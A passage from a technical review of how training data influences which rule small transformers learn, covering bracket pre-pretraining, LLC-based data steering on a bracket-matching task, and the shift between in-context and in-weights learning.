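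It is also not certain what the successful networks learned. A network could skip one auxiliary for every "who" or "that" it has passed, then move the next one. This rule needs only a count, but it gives the right answer for sentences like those above. Perfect scores on the unfamiliar questions are therefore stronger evidence against the first-auxiliary rule than for the idea that the network represents the sentence as a tree. Qin and colleagues did not look inside the networks. Researchers have used brackets to study whether attention heads can predict a network's rule.

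### Mixed data and unstable runs

Small changes in the mix had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks trained on a mix with 99% right-branching statements reliably learned the linear rule, but those trained only on right-branching statements learned neither rule and scored about 25%, close to guessing.

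So data that favours the hierarchical rule when there is a lot of it can help a network settle on the linear rule when there is only a little. Anyone using data to steer a network would need to test the actual mix, because using less of the data that worked may not simply produce a weaker form of the same effect.

Mixed data also made training unstable. In many runs, accuracy on the familiar questions stayed at 100% while accuracy on the unfamiliar ones swung up and down until the end of training. Qin and colleagues measured this by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes:

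$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \big|\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\big|.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy on unfamiliar questions at test $t$, and $|T|$ is the number of tests. Runs with a low score had settled at either 0% or 100% accuracy, whatever the mix. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable seeds ended with the linear rule and others with the hierarchical one. The unstable runs ended in between, and stopping them a few thousand steps earlier might have given a very different result.

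On McCoy and co-authors' original data, every seed went through a stage of following the linear rule, scoring 0% on the unfamiliar questions. Some later moved towards the hierarchical rule, a delayed change that Murty and co-authors had called structural grokking. Qin and colleagues attribute it to competition between the two kinds of statement, since networks trained on a mix dominated by one kind tended to settle without a long transition.

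The variety of sentence structures mattered as well. The researchers kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements but changed how many distinct grammatical structures they contained:

- With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks memorised. When there was only one, they applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that structure or a similar one, and scored about 25% on very different sentences.
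- With roughly 5 to 20, many runs were unstable.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

The same three stages appeared with data that favoured the linear rule. This suggests that the kind of sentence influences which rule a network learns, while variety influences whether it learns a general rule. The networks had a vocabulary of only 72 words, so the exact numbers are unlikely to apply to ordinary text.

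### Brackets before text

The repeated statements in these experiments were part of the same training run as the questions. Researchers have also supplied the helpful structure in an earlier training stage, using an artificial language with no words or meaning.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call this "pre-pretraining". They trained new models of the Pythia type on strings from a formal language, meaning a set of strings defined by exact rules, and then on ordinary web text. They compared four languages:

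| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | one type of bracket, properly nested | ((())) |
| $k$-Dyck | $k$ types of bracket, properly nested | ([{}]) |
| $k$-Shuffle Dyck | every bracket closes, but pairs may cross | ([{])} |
| Copy language | a string followed by itself | 123123 |

They hypothesised that a good first language should have a hierarchical structure like that of natural language and be easy for a transformer to learn. For the second condition, they used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Every C-RASP program can be implemented as a transformer. A C-RASP program can recognise $k$-Shuffle Dyck by keeping a separate count for each type of bracket and checking that no count falls below zero and that all of them end at zero. No C-RASP program can recognise $k$-Dyck with two or more types of bracket, which also requires remembering the order in which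 the brackets opened.

The main comparison used models with 160 million parameters, trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. For each formal language, the first stage ran for whichever of the tested lengths worked best. The other first stages lasted 500 steps.

| First stage | Loss on web text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% |
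| $k$-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| $k$-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Copy language | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% |
| Random bits | 3.810 | 71.2% |

Training first on random strings, a control for the extra stage of training, made the loss worse. Other controls imitated $k$-Shuffle Dyck by keeping the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but not the rule. All of them did worse than the real language, though they improved as they copied more of its statistics. The structure of the brackets therefore seems to matter.

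The evidence for the full hypothesis is weaker. 1-Dyck meets both conditions but did worse than $k$-Dyck, which is not definable in C-RASP. That comparison isn't entirely fair because 1-Dyck has only one type of bracket, but $k$-Dyck also came within 0.002 of $k$-Shuffle Dyck. $k$-Shuffle Dyck had a clearer advantage in speed, working best after 500 steps while $k$-Dyck needed about 1,000. Training on brackets for longer than the best length made the models worse at language.

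The effect on grammar was also small. Accuracy on BLiMP rose from 71.0% to 71.8%, which is within the uncertainty of the two scores, and accuracy fell on some kinds of sentence. The change was larger on a test where a list of words appears twice and the model has to predict the second copy. The loss fell from 3.393 to 3.297, well outside the margin of error.

A one-billion-parameter model trained first on $k$-Shuffle Dyck reached the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the baseline's 1.63 billion. Some of this reduction may not depend on brackets. In the smaller models, each step of $k$-Shuffle Dyck replaced about 7.2 steps of web text, but each step of a separate first stage on other web text, with its own gradual increase in the learning rate, replaced about 6.7. Much of the benefit at that size could therefore come from a short, separate first stage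 on data with some useful structure.

### Do models reuse the same heads?

Hu and colleagues tested whether mechanisms from the first stage survived the training on text. After the bracket stage, they used a pruning method to find the half of the attention heads that best preserved the model's performance on brackets. They then trained the full model on web text. Finally, they left those heads intact, replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, and measured how well the model handled language.

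The chosen heads did much better than random halves of the heads ($p \ll 0.001$) or the half the pruning method rejected. Keeping only the chosen heads harmed judgements about word forms more than those about syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that bracket training had prepared these heads to track structure.

This is reasonable evidence that the heads that mattered for brackets went on to matter for English, but it doesn't establish that they performed the same computation in both. A head might have learned to match brackets, then changed during training on text while remaining important. Some heads may also be important whatever the model has learned. Applying the same selection to a model first trained on random strings would help to test that last possibility.

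Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used a different method to find which parts of a network hold what it learned in a first stage of training. They trained models on procedural data, the output of simple algorithms such as sorting a list, removing duplicates from it or updating a row of cells by a fixed rule. They then transferred only the attention layers or only the MLPs to a new model and gave the remaining parts random weights.

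On small diagnostic tasks, the difference could be enormous. One task asked two-layer transformers to find a value that appeared earlier in a sequence next to a given key. The figures are averages over ten seeds:

| First stage | Weights kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 11.3% |
| Removing duplicates | all | 18.9% |
| Removing duplicates | attention only | 88.9% |
| Removing duplicates, and a separate model trained on the row of cells | attention from one, MLPs from the other | 94.4% |

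The attention layers learned something very useful for this task in the first stage, but the MLPs from that stage largely cancelled the benefit. A first stage can teach both a helpful mechanism and one that counteracts it, and the overall result may hide the helpful one.

The researchers also tested two simpler explanations. Shuffling the transferred weights within each layer preserved their sizes but removed the benefit, so the first stage had done more than rescale the starting weights. The transferred heads also concentrated their attention on few tokens, but adding a loss that made attention sharper in general didn't reproduce the gain. When the researchers shuffled the procedural sequences, performance fell to the level of models with no first stage.

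Their results on ordinary text complicate the explanation based on reused heads. After first training on only 2.1 million procedural tokens, a small model matched the baseline on web text with 55% of the usual tokens. The figures were 67% for code with comments and 86% for school-style mathematics problems, the last with 10.4 million procedural tokens. Transferring only the MLPs lowered the web text figure further, to 42%. Attention layers mattered more for code without comments.

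Both results could be right. Hu and colleagues showed that certain heads remained important after training on text, but the MLPs could still provide most of the advantage over a model that started from scratch. The two groups also trained their models on different data first, and a bracket language may train attention in ways that sorting or removing duplicates does not. Transferring the heads and MLPs separately after training on $k$-Shuffle Dyck would help settle this.

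It is also unclear how long the savings last. Hu and colleagues' longest run used about 1.6 billion tokens of text, and Jiang and colleagues trained on up to 10.5 billion. Chen and colleagues found that briefly suppressing SAS benefited BERT after about 13 billion tokens, as estimated from its batch size, but that the benefit had gone by about 39 billion. The effects of formal languages may last longer, since the models and interventions differ, but the runs so far are too short to tell.

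## Matching brackets: choosing training data to select counting or nesting

Hu and colleagues used brackets to prepare language models for text. A simpler bracket task allows a cleaner test of steering, because two short rules fit all the training data and a network's answers to other strings show which rule it follows. Li and colleagues (not the group behind the permutation experiments) trained 270 small transformers on this task to find out whether they could identify a network's rule from its attention. Other researchers then tried to control which rule a network learns by changing its training data.

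### Two rules for one set of strings

The network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and answers true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$, and let $n$ be the length of the string. The two rules are:

- **Equal-Count:** answer true if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- **Nested:** answer true if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

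| String | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | true | true | yes |
| `(((())` | false | false | yes |
| `))((` | true | false | no |

The training set had 200,000 different strings. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. Li and colleagues kept strings like `))((`, which satisfy Equal-Count but not Nested, for a separate test of 1,000 strings. The Nested score is the percentage of false answers on this test, so it is 100% for a network that follows Nested and 0% for one that follows Equal-Count.

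The networks had one, two or three layers, each with two or four attention heads. The researchers also tried three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Every network got at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind right.

On the test strings, 66 networks had a Nested score of exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%, though only three reached 100%. When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers, they found clusters around the two rules, which they take as evidence that following a rule is all or nothing. But well over a hundred networks scored between 10% and 90%, so many had learned something messier than either rule.

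### What influenced the choice

Depth had a large effect. No one-layer network learned Nested, and 61 of the 90 scored exactly 0%. Two-layer networks leaned most towards Nested, while three-layer networks varied the most. The number of heads made no detectable difference.

Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in one-layer and three-layer networks but Nested in two-layer ones. Every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay learned Nested. This is evidence against the idea that weight decay selects the simpler rule, unless which rule is simpler depends on the architecture.

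The Nested score also depended on chance. With all settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move it by more than 90 percentage points. The two changes had effects of similar size.

A third cluster contained 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. On the test strings, these networks followed a heuristic that the researchers call First-Symbol, which answers true if the first bracket opens and false if it closes. Their Nested score was about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. The 18 networks gave nearly identical answers, so their near-chance score was not the result of random guessing.

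First-Symbol would accept half of the false strings in the training data, so these networks must have used something more accurate on strings like those. Li and colleagues suggest that First-Symbol is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they trained on. Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks that ended with Equal-Count had passed through a stage with the same 55% score, and all the one-layer networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused computations, ended with Equal-Count. The researchers did not locate the leftover computation inside a network.

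### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

The researchers wanted to know whether someone could have predicted a network's rule without the test strings. Each network outputs its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they examined how much attention goes from this marker to each earlier position. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. A properly nested string has no violations, and every test string has at least one.

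A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head had a Nested score above 50%. The absence of a hierarchical head was less informative, because only 68% of the networks that scored above 50% had one.

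The researchers compared this predictor with two others on networks not used to fit any of them. One used general statistics of the attention, such as its largest weight, and the other used only the depth, number of heads and weight decay. The figures below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network from the Nested cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

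| Predictor | Networks held out at random | All networks with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same settings were available, the settings alone gave the best predictions. Looking inside the network helped only when its combination of depth and weight decay was new. That case matters more in practice, since nobody trains hundreds of copies of a large model. However, a value of 0.73 still leaves many mistakes.

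### Heads that predict Nested but oppose it

A natural explanation is that hierarchical heads find the violations and the network then rejects the string. To test this, Li and colleagues made every head pay equal attention to all earlier positions. A network could in principle still apply Nested after this change, because earlier theoretical work had shown that uniform attention is enough to check brackets.

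The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were much more common, do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the remaining positions. Equalising the attention lowered the Nested score in networks with violation-detecting heads, as the explanation predicts, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads were therefore associated with Nested even though they made networks follow it less consistently. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern, as did substituting each head's average attention.

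However, this contrast appears when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the test strings, whereas the predictions used their behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. When the heads were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings, equalising attention tended to lower the Nested score for both types. So the experiment shows that a pattern associated with a rule can work against that rule, but not that the heads behind the successful predictions generally did so.

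The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated. A researcher who tested the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Transformers can also use attention itself to match brackets. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers to predict the next bracket in strings with 20 to 40 bracket types. On the harder versions, blocking a closing bracket's attention to the last bracket still open lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by about one point. Probes could also read the nesting depth from these networks, but removing the directions the depth probe used did not lower accuracy.

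### The local learning coefficient

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used Li and colleagues' task and tried to select which rule a network learns by choosing its training data. Their method relies on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a measure of a trained network's complexity.

Suppose training has reached weights $w^*$ at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

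$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights each. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the LLC at the origin is 1, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the volume. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, it is $\tfrac14$, and halving $\epsilon$ leaves 84% of the volume. A low LLC means that the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss. In terms of information, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

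The LLC matters for choosing between solutions because of Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian posterior assigns every possible setting of the weights a probability, proportional to a prior probability times $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $L_n$ is the average training loss. The total probability around a solution depends on how low the loss gets and how much volume has a low loss. For solutions A and B, the leading terms are

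$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

If the two losses are equal, the first term disappears and the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC.

With 200,000 examples, $\log n$ is about 12.2. By these terms alone, an LLC advantage of 0.1 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, and an advantage of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1. But a difference of only 0.0001 in average loss contributes 20 to the sum, more than the 12.2 from an LLC difference of 1. The LLC therefore determines which solution is favored only when the losses are extremely close, and two networks with perfect accuracy can differ in loss by more than 0.0001. Wang and Murfet treat the loss of both bracket solutions as zero.

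Adding strings that both rules classify correctly can change each solution's LLC, because it affects how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from that solution. A researcher can therefore use such strings to favour one rule without adding any example that contradicts the other.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network. Lau and colleagues instead take many small, noisy training steps that a penalty keeps close to $w^*$, and measure how far the loss rises on average:

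$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the weights in place. The average rise is small if most nearby weights work almost as well as $w^*$.

### From a desired change to a change in the data

The next step is to find out which strings affect which solution. Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) had applied to small language models. Let $\phi$ be some measurable property of the weights, and let $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ be its average over the posterior when the data mix shifts by a small amount $h$. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average responds:

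$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0}.$$

If the shift gives more weight to a single string $x$, this equals

$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_x - L\big),$$

where $\ell_x$ is the loss on that string and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance comes from the same noisy steps as the LLC estimate, so measuring the effect of a string does not require retraining the network with more copies of it.

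For the bracket task, $\phi$ is the rise in loss around one solution, and averaging this rise gives the LLC estimate. If $\chi_x^N$ is positive, giving string $x$ more weight should therefore raise the LLC of the Nested solution and make the posterior favour it less. The corresponding value for the Equal-Count solution is $\chi_x^{EQ}$.

Measuring $m$ strings at both solutions gives a matrix $\chi$ with two rows and $m$ columns. If $dh$ lists the changes in the weights of the strings, the predicted changes in the two LLCs, up to a constant, are

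$$d\mu = \chi\,dh.$$

To steer, a researcher starts with the desired $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$. Many answers exist, because there are only two targets and a large number of strings. The smallest is

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu = \chi^T(\chi\chi^T)^{-1}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the part of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The second form holds when neither row is a multiple of the other.

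To favour Nested, its LLC should fall by some amount $\epsilon$ and that of Equal-Count should rise by the same amount, so $d\mu = (-\epsilon, \epsilon)^T$. Let $a$ be the sum of the squared susceptibilities for Nested, $c$ the same sum for Equal-Count, and $b$ the sum of the products of the two values for each string. Multiplying out gives

$$dh = \frac{\epsilon}{ac-b^2}\Big[(a+b)\,\chi^{EQ} - (b+c)\,\chi^{N}\Big].$$

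If $a = c$, this reduces to

$$dh = \frac{\epsilon}{a-b}\,\big(\chi^{EQ} - \chi^N\big),$$

so each string's weight should change in proportion to the gap between its two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet derive the gap rule by also assuming $b = 0$, but equal sums of squares are enough.

Here is a small example with three strings and invented values:

| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
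| Susceptibility for Nested | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Susceptibility for Equal-Count | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gap | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Change in weight for $\epsilon = 0.3$ | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

Here $a = c = 6$ and $b = -3$, so each gap is multiplied by $0.3/9$. The predicted change for Nested is $2(-0.1) - 1(0.1) = -0.3$, and for Equal-Count it is $-1(-0.1) + 2(0.1) = 0.3$, as intended. The gap is less reliable if one solution responds more strongly than the other. Doubling the Nested row makes the exact weight changes −0.05, +0.1 and −0.05, but the gap for string 3 becomes $+1$, so using the gap would increase that string's weight instead of reducing it.

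### Retraining with near misses

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. To represent Nested, they averaged the values from the three networks with the highest Nested scores (all about 91%). The three with the lowest scores (11%, 0.1% and 0%) represented Equal-Count. They then looked for strings with large gaps, and two recognisable types emerged:

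- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. They had high susceptibility for Nested, so adding them should favour Equal-Count.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones. An example is `))(())`. Adding them should favour Nested.

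The researchers used judgement as well as the formula in this step. The strings whose gaps most favoured Nested were properly nested and had no obvious pattern. The researchers instead chose the almost equal strings because they were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

They then made two new training sets by replacing some of the original false strings. One received two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings, and the other received four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. Both rules label every added string false, so either rule still fits all the data.

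For each training set, they trained 100 new networks, using ten seeds and ten data orders. They also measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on each set.

| Training data | LLCs compared with the original data | Mean Nested score of new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| Almost nested strings added | much higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| Almost equal strings added | lower for both, with a larger fall for Nested | 49.7% |

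Some networks learned Nested from the original data, but adding the almost nested strings steered all 100 to Equal-Count. The LLCs also moved as planned.

Steering towards Nested only partly worked. The average rose by about 19 percentage points, but many networks still didn't follow the rule. If the networks were independent, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors, even with scores as spread out as these averages allow. But the networks shared ten seeds and ten data orders, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

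Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to how rare each type of string was at first. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal. By those figures, the first new dataset had roughly 70 times as many almost nested strings as before, while the second had only about 20 times as many almost equal ones.

Both results also have a simpler explanation. An almost nested string has violations only at the very end, so they are harder to find than usual, but the final count still gives the answer. An almost equal string contains many violations, but its count is off by only two. Counting is therefore relatively easy on the first type and relatively hard on the second. Someone who understood the two rules might have chosen the same strings without measuring any susceptibilities. Comparing the method with such hand-picked data would show how much the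 measurements add. Another control, replacing the same number of strings with repeated random ones, would test the effect of repetition. Wang and Murfet report neither comparison.

### Why the second dataset moved the LLCs the wrong way

The almost equal strings should have raised the LLC of Equal-Count, but it fell. The change favoured Nested only because Nested's LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes may have been too large for the formula, which applies only to tiny ones. This is plausible, since they replaced about two thirds of the original false strings.

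The way they selected strings could also have contributed. They ranked strings by the difference between the two susceptibilities, which can be large even when the Equal-Count value is negative. A string with values of −1 for Equal-Count and −5 for Nested has the same gap as one with values of 4 and 0. Adding the first string should lower both LLCs, while adding the second should raise Equal-Count's LLC. A researcher who wanted a particular change in each LLC would have to check the two values separately.

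Another possible cause is that the susceptibility doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the LLC on new data. When the data mix shifts, the formula changes the posterior but keeps the loss inside $\phi$ fixed at the original data, while the LLCs measured afterwards use the loss on the new data. For example, if there is only one weight and the loss is $\tfrac12 kw^2$, data that doubles $k$ halves the average rise in the original loss but leaves the LLC on the new data at $\tfrac12$. The linear formula could therefore predict a change in complexity where there is none.

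### What the method needs in advance

Wang and Murfet could measure susceptibilities at both solutions only because Li and colleagues had already trained networks that used them. The method can make a known solution more or less common, but in this form it can't produce an algorithm that no available network has learned. To steer away from a harmful solution, someone would first need a network that had learned it and a way to recognise it. The measurements for Nested may also have included parts of another computation, since even its best examples scored only about 91%.

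The amount of computation is another obstacle. In the same paper, collecting susceptibilities to re-weight data for an induction circuit took about 500 times as much computation as training the small language model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, so measuring them is feasible beyond the bracket networks. Steering is harder because it requires measurements on much of the training data and then another training run.

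### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The argument from LLCs is about the Bayesian posterior, but the researchers trained their networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the connection between the two is a hypothesis.

Some of the best evidence for it comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual way of training on small batches of examples. For each experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each set of answers to a small test appeared. These frequencies correlated strongly with estimated posterior probabilities on several small classification tasks, including images and film reviews. There were smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size and the optimiser. The estimates used an approximation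 that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but the bracket transformers are narrow.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives that training approximately samples from a version of the posterior, but it assumes that the steps are small, each batch is a tiny part of the dataset, and the gradient noise changes slowly as the weights move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, instead compare late training to diffusion through a porous material. In their model, the weights settle into a modified posterior that also depends on which regions training can reach, so training may rarely find a solution that the unmodified posterior favours.

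Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, writes that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to favor solutions with a low LLC. He studies a simplified process that follows the gradient with equal random noise in every direction. Lau and colleagues' loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero along the lines $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$, which have LLCs of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$ away from the origin. Larsson's analysis suggests that weights starting on the first line should drift along it until they reach the second, then stay there.

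This would lead training toward solutions with low LLCs, but Larsson has not proved that the process converges to the motion he describes, and real gradient noise is not equal in every direction. The predicted drift also follows a connected path of minimum-loss solutions. Nobody has shown that such a path connects the Nested and Equal-Count solutions, so the result may not apply to the choice between them.

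The retraining only partly tests the hypothesis. Wang and Murfet check whether the split between the two rules moves in the predicted direction, which it did both times, but not whether its size agrees with the measured LLCs. If networks were samples from the posterior, the leading terms of the formula would predict how many learn each rule. A seven-to-three split would correspond to an LLC difference of only about 0.07, and with a difference of 1, almost no networks would learn the less favoured rule.

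## Using the context or recalling from the weights: switching between two strategies

Wang and Murfet counted how many bracket networks followed each rule at the end of training. On some tasks, such a count depends heavily on when training stops, because a network can change its strategy long after it has mastered the training data. Researchers have studied these changes most closely in networks that can either copy an answer from their input or recall it from their weights.

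Suppose a transformer has to label a handwritten character, and its input also contains a few other characters with their labels. It could find a matching character in the input and copy its label. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL), although the weights don't change. The network could instead recall a link between character and label that training stored in its weights, which is in-weights learning (IWL). A language model needs both abilities, because it has to recall what common words mean and also handle a name that a user has just invented.

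### Telling the strategies apart

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced what became the standard test. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 handwritten examples of each. A training sequence has eight pictures, each followed by its label, and then a ninth picture, the query, whose label the network has to predict. Each character usually keeps the same label throughout training, so if the query's character is also among the first eight, both strategies give the right answer.

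To separate them, researchers change the labels or the characters in the input. In this example, character X had label 24 throughout training, character Y had label 25, and the query is X:

| Labelled characters in the input | Answer by copying | Answer by recall |
|---|---|---|
| X = 24, Y = 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X = 25, Y = 24 (flipped) | 25 | 24 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 (new labels) | 0 | 24 |
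| other characters only | none | 24 |

Chan and colleagues measured ICL with new labels, using characters the network had never seen. They compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%. They measured IWL with inputs like the last row, where guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries. Later experiments added the flipped labels, which put the two strategies in conflict.

### How the training data favour one strategy

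Some of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's character appeared three times among the eight labelled pictures. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't simply output the commonest label. The other sequences contained characters picked at random. Chan and colleagues found that several changes to the data strengthened ICL:

- A larger share of bursty sequences strengthened ICL and weakened IWL.
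- Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did a further increase to 12,800 using rotated and mirrored pictures. Networks with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of encounters with each character.
- Giving each character several possible labels, with one label used throughout any given sequence, also strengthened ICL.
- More varied drawings of each character made memorising harder and strengthened ICL, although they made matching harder too.

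ICL required both burstiness and a large number of characters. It also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the ICL test, even after a broad search over training settings.

In all of these experiments, one strategy grew at the expense of the other. The two coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues sampled characters from a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character with rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With 12,800 equally common characters ($\alpha = 0$), the networks learned only ICL. At $\alpha = 1$, they did well on the ICL test and also memorised the ten most common characters, but with a stronger skew they lost ICL.

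The formula suggests why the middle value works. At $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of draws, while the rarest comes up about once in 128,000. The network sees a few characters often enough to memorise them but still needs another method for the rest. At $\alpha = 2$, the top ten make up about 94% of draws, so copying adds little. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an $\alpha$ close to 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the network trains.

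### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues trained theirs for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They made every sequence bursty, so the network could always solve the task by copying. ICL still peaked and then faded, and IWL slowly replaced it. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the network was losing ICL.

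Deeper networks lost ICL about as quickly as shallow ones. Training on more characters slowed the loss. A moderate skew in how often each character appeared also slowed it, and delayed the ICL peak. In one comparison with the total fixed at 256,000 pictures, networks trained on 12,800 characters with 20 pictures each reached a higher ICL peak and lost ICL more slowly than networks trained on 1,600 characters with 160 each.

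It is odd for a network to abandon a strategy that already solves its task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches perfectly, because a head always gives a little weight to the wrong pictures. The loss rewards confidence as well as correct answers, so recall could keep an advantage even when both strategies always give the right answer. They had not tested this explanation.

The most effective remedy they found was a penalty on the squared size of the weights (L2 regularisation). At suitable strengths, ICL lasted to the end of training, but IWL faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, ICL still faded. Penalising the MLPs or the part that encodes the pictures preserved ICL, but penalising only the attention layers didn't. This fits the idea that memorised labels are stored mostly outside the attention layers and crowd out copying as they accumulate. Each experiment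 used only two seeds, but these gave similar results.

### Rival strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input contained only two labelled characters and a query.

The strategy that replaced ICL used information stored in the network's weights to choose among the labels in the input. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). When the correct label was in the input but next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the input, the network was right only 0.08% of the time.

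Copying relied on an induction circuit, in which the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it. The second layer finds the label whose character matches the query and copies it to the output. In CIWL, the first layer's heads attend to the label itself instead of the character before it. The second layer finds the label that was paired with the query's character in training and copies it.

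The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier saved versions of the network with the final one, those versions behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at any point stopped the behaviour from changing further.

Because the two strategies share a second layer, each can help the other form. A new network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer of a network that had switched to CIWL. That layer might have kept traces of earlier copying, so they repeated the test with second layers from a network whose data had never allowed copying. These also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Once CIWL had fully formed, switching the network to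 data that allowed both strategies no longer produced copying. This dependence on timing resembles the critical periods proposed for learning grammar.

Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", and describe it with a small model. Four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have to reach target values, marked with stars, under the loss

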